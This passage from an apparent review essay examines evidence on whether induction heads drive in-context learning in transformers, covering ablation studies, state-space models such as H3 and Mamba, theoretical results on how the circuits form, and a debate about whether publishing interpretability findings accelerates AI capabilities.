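$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar a$ is the head's average output on intact prompts for the task, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the probability the model gives to the right answer $y$. The final score is an average over many tasks. A head scores highly if its output alone tells the rest of the model what it is supposed to do.

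The antonym prompt shows the difference from induction most clearly. A literal induction head can only copy words already in the prompt. A function-vector head could add a signal meaning something like "give the opposite" at the last colon, and later layers could then turn "early" into "late".

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models: seven from the open Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by between 5% and 15% in the other five. Yet the two scores are related. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranks similarly high on function-vector score.

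They then removed between 1% and 20% of the heads by mean ablation and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. At first they chose the heads with the highest scores. Removing induction heads hurt performance more than removing random heads, which agrees with Crosbie and Shutova, but removing function-vector heads hurt it more still.

In the crucial experiment, Yin and Steinhardt repeated the removals but, when removing induction heads, kept any that were also among the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing the remaining induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing the remaining function-vector heads still reduced it a lot. The gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally.

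On the falling-loss measure, by contrast, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank as the models grew. Yin and Steinhardt therefore proposed calling that measure the "token-loss difference" and keeping the term "in-context learning" for few-shot tasks.

This is the best evidence so far against the popular version of the hypothesis, but the comparison favours function-vector heads in one respect. Researchers choose these heads because they help a model answer few-shot prompts correctly, and then test them on few-shot prompts, whereas they choose induction heads for how they behave on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for choosing and testing, so the result is not circular, but one would still expect function-vector heads to do better because the test used to choose them is more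 like the final test. That can't explain why the other induction heads did no better than random heads.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Bansal and colleagues had suggested that training models to have more and stronger induction heads might improve in-context learning. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried something close to this in models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Early in training, they mixed in snippets of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens, then gradually phased the snippets out. They used the same amount of computation for every model of a given size.

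The snippets increased induction activity, but few-shot performance barely changed. At 1 billion parameters, the best model trained with snippets averaged 24.3 on 14 standard benchmarks, against 24.2 for the model trained only on natural text. On 19 simpler tasks, of the kind researchers use to find function vectors, the natural-text model did best. The benchmark scores are so low that an improvement would be hard to detect, so they are weaker evidence than the results on the simpler tasks.

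Sabry and Belz also removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This reduced performance more than removing random heads did, and the relative loss was largest in the models that had never seen the snippets. The extra induction heads in the other models seem to have been redundant. A high induction score therefore shows what a head can do, but is a poor guide to how much the model depends on it.

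In the most direct follow-up to Yin and Steinhardt's work, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (October 2026), Kapl, Maile and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens. One was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. Another began with four layers and grew to 36 as the researchers repeatedly copied layers from its middle. The third ran one block of eight layers twice.

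They removed heads by mean ablation, with the same precaution about overlap, and found the same division in all three models. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, and induction heads for the token-loss difference. But the grown and looped models depended more on their induction heads than the ordinary one did, on both measures. How much a large model uses induction therefore depends partly on how its developers built it, and there may be no single answer for all transformers.

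Kapl and colleagues also measured how much removing heads raised the loss at each position in a text, and the results reveal a problem with the original score. After the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads from the ordinary model raised the loss by a roughly steady amount. The increase from removing induction heads grew further into the text but never became as large. Removing induction heads nevertheless affected the score more.

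The score is the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so it doesn't register an increase in loss that is the same at both. Suppose removing one group of heads raises the loss by 0.30 at both tokens, while removing another raises it by 0.05 at the 50th and 0.20 at the 500th. The score stays the same in the first case and falls by 0.15 in the second. By this measure, only the second group matters for in-context learning, although removing the first raises the loss more at both tokens.

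The looped model is a real example of this. Its loss fell more over the course of a text than the ordinary model's, but it predicted the next token less well throughout.

### Why the verdicts differ

Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of their disagreement with earlier work. It explains much of their disagreement with Olsson and colleagues, who measured falling loss and were largely right about it in the models they could test, but it can't explain the one with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy.

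Overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads better explains why Crosbie and Shutova found that removing induction heads hurt in-context learning. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores, and some of those may also have been function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads hurt, before they began sparing the heads that were both kinds. But sparing those heads does not prove that induction is irrelevant in them, because it leaves open which of their two abilities the model was using.

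The tasks also differed. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the answer was always a label such as "Foo" that had already appeared in the prompt, so a head that found the most similar example and copied its label would get it right. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as giving an antonym, ask for a word that isn't in the prompt. Induction heads could well be essential for copying labels but nearly useless for tasks like these. Nobody has yet tested this by running Crosbie and Shutova's tasks with Yin and Steinhardt's precaution.

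The ablation method matters less than one might expect, at least for few-shot tasks. Yin and Steinhardt got similar results when they replaced a head's output with zero or with the output of another head. Other experimental design choices can affect what a study detects.

Olsson and colleagues froze the attention patterns in their ablations, so they could not detect heads that help guide where later heads attend. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context matching" heads that seem to do this by identifying which of several patterns a text is following. Removing one of these heads made a later induction head much worse at attending to the right token, and removing more of them lowered the models' accuracy.

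Removing one head at a time can make a mechanism look unimportant if the model has spare copies of it. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) set the best induction head to zero in small open models and compared the effect on a copying task with that of removing each of 24 random heads. The best induction head stood out clearly in two models with 125 and 160 million parameters, but the effect was weak or undetectable in the GPT-2 family.

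The same study found that removing the MLP layer next to the induction head reduced copying as much as removing the head, or more. In a model with 70 million parameters, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP layer and by 1.41 without the head. This does not show that the MLP layer does more of the copying, because removing an entire layer is a much bigger change than removing one head. But Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, reached a compatible result with a gentler method. He slightly weakened one token's vector at the input of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and traced how the change spread through a repeated sequence of random tokens. Attention and MLP layers contributed almost equally to the induction part of the signal. Even simple copying in a normal model may therefore depend on more than attention heads.

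Removing many heads together can be misleading because their effects can cancel. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, examined candidate function-vector heads in three Pythia models. Each prompt contained four pairs of digits labelled A or B by a hidden rule (for example, A if the digits add up to more than 7), and the model had to label a fifth pair. Some heads supported the right answer and others worked against it.

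In the 410-million-parameter model, removing the supporting heads lowered the relative log-probability of the right answer by 0.25 nats, and removing the opposing heads raised it by 0.29. Removing both groups changed it by almost nothing, so someone who removed them only together would have concluded that none of these heads mattered to the task. In principle, the same could be true of the induction heads that Yin and Steinhardt found to be no more important than random ones. There is no evidence of this, but they removed the heads as a group, so their experiment could not have detected it.

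All these studies also depend on the prefix-matching score to find induction heads. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes an attempt to stop models from forming induction heads by penalizing high scores during training. The scores fell, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. In one example, a head learned to get the information from the position next to the one the score checks. Ordinary training creates no pressure to avoid high scores, but the experiment shows that a head with a low score can still contribute to copying.

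### Heads that change their role

The answer also depends on the stage of training. Yin and Steinhardt tracked individual heads through eight snapshots of each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, after about 2 billion tokens, which is close to the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw their phase change. Function-vector heads appeared much later, at around step 16,000, and kept getting stronger until the end of training.

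Many function-vector heads began as induction heads. Their induction scores rose early in training, as other heads' did, then fell as their function-vector scores grew. No head changed from a function-vector head into an induction head. Few-shot accuracy began to improve around when induction heads appeared, and kept improving long after their induction scores had levelled off.

This fits a caution by Olsson and colleagues, who thought their case was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. Induction heads may cause the first jump in few-shot learning even if the finished model relies mostly on something else.

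Yin and Steinhardt offer two explanations for why some heads' induction scores fall as they become function-vector heads. They favour the idea that induction is a stepping stone, which the model stops using once it has learned something better. The alternative is that these heads keep doing induction but also take on other work, which lowers their induction scores. If so, function-vector heads with no sign of induction should matter less, but removing them did a lot of damage. However, some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, which the stepping-stone idea doesn't explain.

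One could test the idea by removing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form, but this may be difficult. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that when the weights of induction heads were reset partway through training, the model grew more of them than it would have otherwise. When the optimizer's record of past updates for those heads was also reset, the model got stuck trying to relearn them.

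The change of role also makes the hypothesis less clear, because it covers fuzzy induction heads as well as literal ones. A head that looks back from the last colon to the earlier answers and copies what they have in common could count as a very fuzzy induction head or as a function-vector head. By the paper's formal definition, a head that can no longer copy random tokens is not an induction head, but a defender of the hypothesis could reasonably reply that the definition was only a convenient test. To settle this, researchers would have to work out from the weights what function-vector heads match on and what they copy, which they did not attempt in these ablation studies.

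### "Some" and "the majority"

Ablations that the original paper lacked now provide strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute *some* in-context learning in large models, under either meaning of the term. Removing induction heads damages pattern recognition from examples in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, and it reduces the token-loss difference in models with up to 7 billion. For few-shot learning, though, some of the effect may come from heads that are also function-vector heads.

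The claim that induction heads contribute *the majority* of in-context learning has to be judged separately for each of the term's two meanings. If in-context learning means few-shot learning, the claim is probably false for most tasks in models above a billion parameters, though it may still be true for tasks where the model can copy its answer from the prompt.

It remains open whether induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, if the term means that loss falls later in the context, as it does in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads." Induction heads contribute more to the token-loss difference than function-vector heads do, in models from at least three families. But this doesn't show that they account for more than half of it, and their lead shrinks as models grow. Nobody removed induction heads specifically from OPT-66B, the largest model in any of these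 studies.

It isn't clear that "the majority" of in-context learning has a definite meaning in a large model. The induction head in the *Harry Potter* example is useless without the previous-token head that feeds it. If removing either one destroyed 80% of the in-context learning, each would seem to contribute the majority, and the two shares would add up to 160%. The original experiment avoided this problem in small attention-only models by freezing the attention patterns, which makes the heads' contributions roughly add up to the total. They don't in models with MLP layers, so testing the claim there would first require deciding how to calculate each head's share.

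## How machine learning academics used the induction head

Many machine learning academics used the idea of the induction head without taking a side on how much of in-context learning induction heads explain. They also changed the term's meaning. Elhage and colleagues had used it for a component inside a model. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a handbook of transformer constructions, credits them with the term but defines it as a task for a whole transformer. When A comes up again, the transformer must output whatever followed A last time. Researchers can set this task for any kind of network, including those without attention heads.

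### A test for new architectures

Attention is expensive on long texts because the model compares every token with every earlier one. State-space models avoid this by keeping a summary of fixed size, called the state, which they update at each token:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i$$

Here $u_i$ is the input, $x_i$ the state and $y_i$ the output, and training sets the four matrices. By 2022 these models did very well on audio but lagged behind transformers on text. It wasn't clear whether the architecture caused the gap or whether people had simply spent far more money and effort on transformers.

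Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) tested models on two small tasks in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*. In the one they named "induction head", a model reads a sequence of 30 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 20. A special marker appears somewhere in the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed the marker the first time. For example, the answer to "a b # f g h #" is "f". The other task, associative recall, appears in a 2016 paper on neural network memory. The model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2".

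The table gives the percentage accuracy of two-layer models. S4D and Gated State Spaces were existing state-space models, and Fu and colleagues designed the H3 layer in response to those models' failures.

| Model | Induction head | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

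Fu and colleagues concluded that the older models lacked two abilities: remembering the token that comes after a particular event, and comparing tokens at different positions. H3 adds both by combining two state-space models with multiplication:

$$Q \odot \mathrm{SSM}_{\text{diag}}\big(\mathrm{SSM}_{\text{shift}}(K) \odot V\big)$$

The layer computes $Q$, $K$ and $V$ from the input, as an attention head computes its queries, keys and values, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. Suppose the sequence contains "a 2" and later "a". The shift model delays the keys by one step, so at "2" the layer still has a record that the previous token was "a". Because of that record, multiplying by $V$ lets "2" through to the diagonal model, which stores it for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, multiplying by $Q$ retrieves the stored "2".

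The delay acts as a previous-token head, so one H3 layer can do what takes two layers of ordinary attention. The delay closely resembles the smeared keys with which Olsson and colleagues got one-layer transformers to form induction heads, although Fu and colleagues say they were inspired by linear attention, a form of attention that omits the softmax and needs less computation.

The new layer, H3, also helped on real text. The researchers trained models with about 125 million parameters on 50 billion tokens of web pages and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss (lower is better). The transformer scored 20.6, H3 21.0, and the two older state-space models 24.0 and 24.9. This is good evidence that the small tasks had exposed a real weakness in the older models.

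It is less clear that H3's ability to perform induction mattered in the models that Fu and colleagues went on to scale up. These were hybrids with two ordinary attention layers. At 125 million parameters, the H3 hybrid scored 19.6, better than the transformer. But a hybrid of Gated State Spaces with two attention layers scored almost the same, 19.8, even though Gated State Spaces had barely beaten guessing on the induction task. Two attention layers are enough to form induction heads, so the other layers presumably no longer had to perform induction.

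A pure H3 model of the same size averaged 40.4 on SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tests, with no examples in the prompt and 43.9 with three. GPT-Neo, a transformer of similar size, averaged 50.8 and 47.2. Fu and colleagues had justified their two tasks by citing Olsson and colleagues for the claim that the abilities these tasks test account for most of a transformer's in-context learning. Their model performed both tasks almost perfectly but still did worse than the transformer on SuperGLUE when it had examples to learn from.

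### Mamba

A year later, Dao and a new co-author used the induction task again to design a more successful model. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, argued that earlier state-space models fail such tasks because their matrices are the same at every step, so they cannot choose what to store. Mamba computes some of these matrices from the current input. In the simplest case, the update becomes

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t\,x_t$$

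where $h_t$ is the state and $g_t$ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. If $g_t$ is close to 0, the model ignores the token and keeps its state. If it is close to 1, the token replaces what was there. A model can therefore store the token after the marker and ignore everything else until the marker returns.

Gu and Dao trained two-layer models on sequences of 256 tokens with a vocabulary of 16, then tested them on much longer sequences. Random guessing would be right about 6% of the time. RoPE and xPos give an attention model information about position, and Hyena is an alternative to attention.

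| Model | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 16,384 | 1,048,576 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, absolute positions | 100 | 58.6 | 26.6 | 18.8 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| Attention, RoPE | 100 | 83.6 | 31.3 | 18.4 | 5.5 | out of memory |
| Attention, xPos | 100 | 99.6 | 67.6 | 25.4 | 7.8 | out of memory |
| H3 | 100 | 80.9 | 39.5 | 23.8 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Hyena | 100 | 100 | 44.1 | 12.5 | 7.0 | 9.8 |
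| Mamba | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Mamba's results are remarkable, but every model in the table scores perfectly at the length it was trained on. The task, which in 2022 had shown which models could do induction at all, here shows which can still do it on sequences far longer than those they were trained on, and attention models are known to struggle with unfamiliar positions. The task also suits a model with a small state, because the model has to remember only one thing. In ordinary text any word might come up again, and a model can't predict which.

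Gu and Dao call the induction task "surprisingly predictive of the in-context learning ability of LLMs". That goes beyond the paper they cite, in which Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training but did not rank models by their accuracy on a task like this. When Sabry and Belz later trained models to do more induction, few-shot performance barely changed.

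Mamba's results on language don't settle how well it learns from context. The version with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3% on common-sense and similar tests, ahead of a transformer of the same size (59.1%) and one more than twice as large (61.7%). But the prompts contained no examples, so these tests mostly measure what the model learned in training.

### How training builds an induction head

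Theorists liked the induction head because it is about the simplest case in which attention layers have to work together. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) studied how training produces one. They generated sequences of 256 characters using the letter-pair frequencies of Shakespeare's plays, except that each of a few "trigger" characters was always followed by the same character, which the researchers picked at random for each sequence. A model can memorize the ordinary letter-pair frequencies, but it has to learn what follows a trigger from earlier text in the same sequence.

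A two-layer transformer with one head per layer predicted the character following a trigger, from the trigger's second appearance onward, with over 99% accuracy if the triggers were always the same and 95% if they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

Bietti and colleagues describe each weight matrix as an associative memory, a sort of lookup table:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^\top$$

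A matrix $W$ can store pairs of random vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns the $v_j$ paired with it and very little else. In an induction circuit, the first-layer attention matrix pairs each position with the previous one, the second-layer attention matrix pairs each trigger with the record that a previous-token head writes about it, and the output matrix pairs each character with its logit.

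The researchers found that the model learns these tables from the top down, starting with the output matrix. At first its attention is spread almost evenly, so the second layer outputs an average of the whole text. That average always includes the right answer, while other characters are there only by chance, so raising the logit of whatever is present helps slightly. Once the output matrix does this, attending to the right position improves the prediction, and the attention matrices can start to learn. When the researchers kept the output matrix frozen, the attention matrices learned nothing.

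Their main theorem shows that three steps of gradient descent can build the whole circuit, one for the output matrix, one for the second layer's attention and one for the first layer's. (Gradient descent is the usual training method, in which each step moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest.) The assumptions are strong:

- The data are unlimited, all characters are equally likely, and there is a single trigger.
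- Only predictions at the trigger's second appearance count.
- The embeddings are random, never change and have very many dimensions.
- The second layer gets its keys only from the first layer's output, and its queries and values only from the original tokens.
- In the last step, a linear approximation replaces the second layer's softmax.

The fourth assumption builds in K-composition, which Elhage and colleagues had to discover in a trained model. The proof also needs a very large vocabulary. In its bound for the second layer, the useful signal is of order $1/T$ and the error may be as large as $T/N$, where $T$ is the length of the text and $N$ is the size of the vocabulary. The signal is guaranteed to exceed the error only if $N$ is much larger than $T^2$. In the experiments $N$ was 65 and $T^2$ was about 65,000, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The circuit formed anyway, and the paper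 calls part of the bound crude. The theorem is more convincing as an explanation of the order in which the parts form than as a guarantee that they will form.

Real training also changes all the matrices at once. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) deals with this case and is probably the strongest theoretical result so far on how the heads form. For a simplified two-layer transformer and a minimal task, it proves that ordinary training keeps the weights in a simple structure. In the experiments, only three quantities within that structure grow, and together they make up an induction head. The paper then assumes that only these three can change and proves how long each takes to emerge for a given context length, with a tight bound on the total time. The theory now addresses something that people can measure in real language models, where the time at which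 the heads form also depends on context length.

### Why one layer is not enough

The proof by Sanford and colleagues that small one-layer transformers fail the induction task concerns what a model can compute, however anyone trains it. In the puzzle behind it, Alice's $k$ bits alternate in a text with Bob's tokens. At the question mark that ends the text, a head's output has the form

$$Y = \frac{A + B}{Z_A + Z_B}$$

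$A$ adds up the values at Alice's positions, each multiplied by the exponential of its attention score, and $Z_A$ adds up those exponentials. $B$ and $Z_B$ do the same for Bob's tokens and the final question mark. Alice can calculate her part without knowing which bit Bob wants, because she knows the last token and therefore the query. For each head she sends $A/Z_A$ and the logarithm of $Z_A$, and Bob works out the rest. If there are $h$ heads, each with $m$ numbers of $p$ bits, the message has $Chmp$ bits for some constant $C$. It must have at least $k$ bits, and the text has $n = 2k+1$ tokens, so

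$$hmp \ge \frac{n-1}{2C}$$

The argument fails for two layers. A second-layer key at one of Alice's positions can depend on the token Bob put next to it, so Alice can no longer calculate her part alone.

The theorem doesn't rule out that one very wide layer could do induction on texts of ordinary length. A layer of GPT-3 has 96 heads, and each moves 128 numbers. At 16 bits per number, that is almost 200,000 bits, while a text of 8,192 tokens contains only about 4,000 of Alice's bits. The theorem also applies only to a model that is right on every possible input. The one-layer models in the experiments were small and probably failed for the simpler reason given in the framework paper, that a first-layer key contains no information about the previous token.

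Other theorists have reused the proof and extended the task. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) starts from the same puzzle about Alice and Bob and shows that a one-layer transformer must grow with the number of connections in a graph to reliably find the next node on a path. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for induction that matches any fixed number of preceding tokens. Redwood's researchers had found these longer matches in their two-layer models, and the result explains why the matching didn't need a third layer.

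In a harder version called $k$-hop, the model repeats the lookup $k$ times. In the text "b c a b a", one lookup from the last "a" leads to the second "b". A second lookup from there goes back to the first "b" and gives "c". According to *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025), the number of layers that one efficient type of transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of $k$. Recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size state along the text, need either a number of layers proportional to $k$ or a memory that grows almost in proportion to the text's length. Mamba is a recurrent model, so its perfect score on a single lookup with one marker is weak evidence of how well it would do on $k$-hop.

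Adding a few attention layers may not fix this in principle. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) studies a related task that chains $L$ lookups, and proves that a model with $L-1$ full attention layers can't always solve it, even with $2^{3L^2}$ linear attention layers after each. For two lookups, that means one full layer and 4,096 linear ones. But the proof only guarantees that the model fails on some text no longer than its size (heads times dimension times precision) raised to the power 1,024. Real texts are far shorter than that limit, so the theorem as it stands gives designers of hybrid models little reason to worry.

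### Induction as gradient descent

All this work treats induction as a way of looking things up. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, published in the same month as the H3 paper, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction might be a simple case of learning.

They gave small transformers a list of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule $y = Wx$, with a new random $W$ for every list, and asked for the output of one more input. Outside a transformer, one could find the rule by gradient descent. Starting from a weight of zero, a single step on the squared error gives the prediction

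$$\hat y = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

where $N$ is the number of examples and $\eta$ is the step size. An attention head without a softmax computes the same thing. It adds up its values, each multiplied by the dot product of a key and the query, so it only needs $y_i$ as the value, $x_i$ as the key and $x$ as the query.

If the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), whose rule is to double the input, and $\eta/N$ is 0.1, the first layer's prediction for the input 3 is 0.1 × (2×1×3 + 4×2×3) = 3. A second layer repeats the step on the remaining errors and raises the prediction to 4.5, and further layers bring it closer to the right answer, 6.

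von Oswald and colleagues showed that training finds this solution. A trained one-layer model made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, including on inputs larger than any in its training data, and its weights matched the construction after a simple rescaling. Deeper models did better than plain gradient descent and closely matched an improved version of it.

The formula also covers ordinary induction. Suppose each $x_i$ is a token in a text, $y_i$ is the token after it, and every vocabulary entry has its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Then $x_i \cdot x$ is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise, so the sum adds up the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current one. At the second "D" in the *Harry Potter* passage, the sum is "urs". *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) describes such a head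 in transformers trained on random sequences. The head attends to every position that came after an earlier occurrence of the current symbol and averages the symbols there, which gives a good estimate of what comes next.

When the researchers put each $x_i$ and $y_i$ in separate tokens, a two-layer model learned to combine neighbouring tokens in its first layer, much as the previous-token head does in the first half of the induction circuit. Soon afterwards, the model's loss dropped to the level of one gradient step.

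These results support the view that the same mechanism can do more than copy. The answer 6 appears nowhere in the examples, just as the right antonym doesn't appear in a list of other antonyms. This makes it more plausible that a mechanism derived from induction could handle few-shot tasks that literal copying can't.

These results leave open whether language models learn in context by gradient descent. The paper's hypothesis covers in-context learning in transformers generally, but its evidence comes from small networks trained to solve regression problems, which seldom appear in ordinary text. The match with gradient descent was also worse in models with a softmax, which language models have. A single step of gradient descent from zero gives the same prediction as averaging the examples' outputs weighted by similarity, so the one-layer results can't show that "gradient descent" is a better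 description than "weighted average". The results for several layers are stronger evidence that it is. The paper says that it probably explains only a limited part of a complex process.

Later work has mostly extended the theory to other artificial data. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) lists examples such as sequences in which each vector is a linear function of the one before it. The ablation tests on large language models show which heads matter for few-shot learning, but not whether those heads compute anything like a gradient step.

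The paper calls its trained transformers mesa-optimizers, though Olsson and colleagues had seen no evidence of mesa-optimizers in their own models. If an induction head can count as a step of optimization, whether these models contain mesa-optimizers depends partly on how one defines an optimizer. Either way, fitting a line to the examples in a prompt is not evidence that a model has the unintended goals that safety researchers worry about.

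### Did publishing the induction head help build better AI?

Nanda told Filan in 2023 that publishing interpretability results might help academics design better models, and so speed up the development of AI that nobody knows how to make safe. This was "by far" his strongest guess for how his work could do harm. His example was a recent paper that introduced a competitor to the transformer. The paper compared the new architecture with induction heads, which seemed to have inspired it. Nanda didn't know whether the architecture was any good. He called it S4, but his description fits H3. S4 is an earlier state-space model, and a simplified version of it was one of the two that failed the induction task in the H3 paper.

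Fu and colleagues cite the induction-heads paper as the inspiration for their tasks, and Mamba took its induction task from them. But Gu and Dao could probably have designed Mamba the same way without hearing of induction heads. Associative recall had been around since 2016 and exposed the same weakness as the induction task, though less starkly. Mamba's other motivating task, copying scattered tokens while ignoring filler, also came from older research and showed the value of selection just as clearly. Adding selection to S4 raised accuracy on that task from 18.3% to 97.0%.

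Nanda published anyway, mainly because of a rule of thumb that people will find these systems easier to align if they have some insight into them. He accepted that if interpretability succeeds as well as he hopes, it should also help people build more capable models. It might still be good enough to check whether a model is safe but not good enough to improve it much, though he thought the opposite was also plausible.

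Filan compared interpretability to scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves with more parameters, data and computing power. Researchers concerned about safety did much of the early work on scaling laws, but Filan thought others had mainly used them to train better models. Nanda agreed that scaling laws had quite possibly done more harm than good, but thought the comparison was weak. He thought anyone could have predicted that scaling laws would be much more useful to a company building AI, and they don't help anyone find out whether a particular model is aligned.

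Nanda was very concerned about publishing work that finds and fixes faults in the most advanced models, but less concerned about publishing general techniques or explanations of particular circuits or small models. H3 complicates this distinction because its designers borrowed an explanation of a particular circuit, first worked out in a two-layer model. Nanda didn't claim to have a principled answer, and told Filan he was "pretty confused about a lot of these questions".
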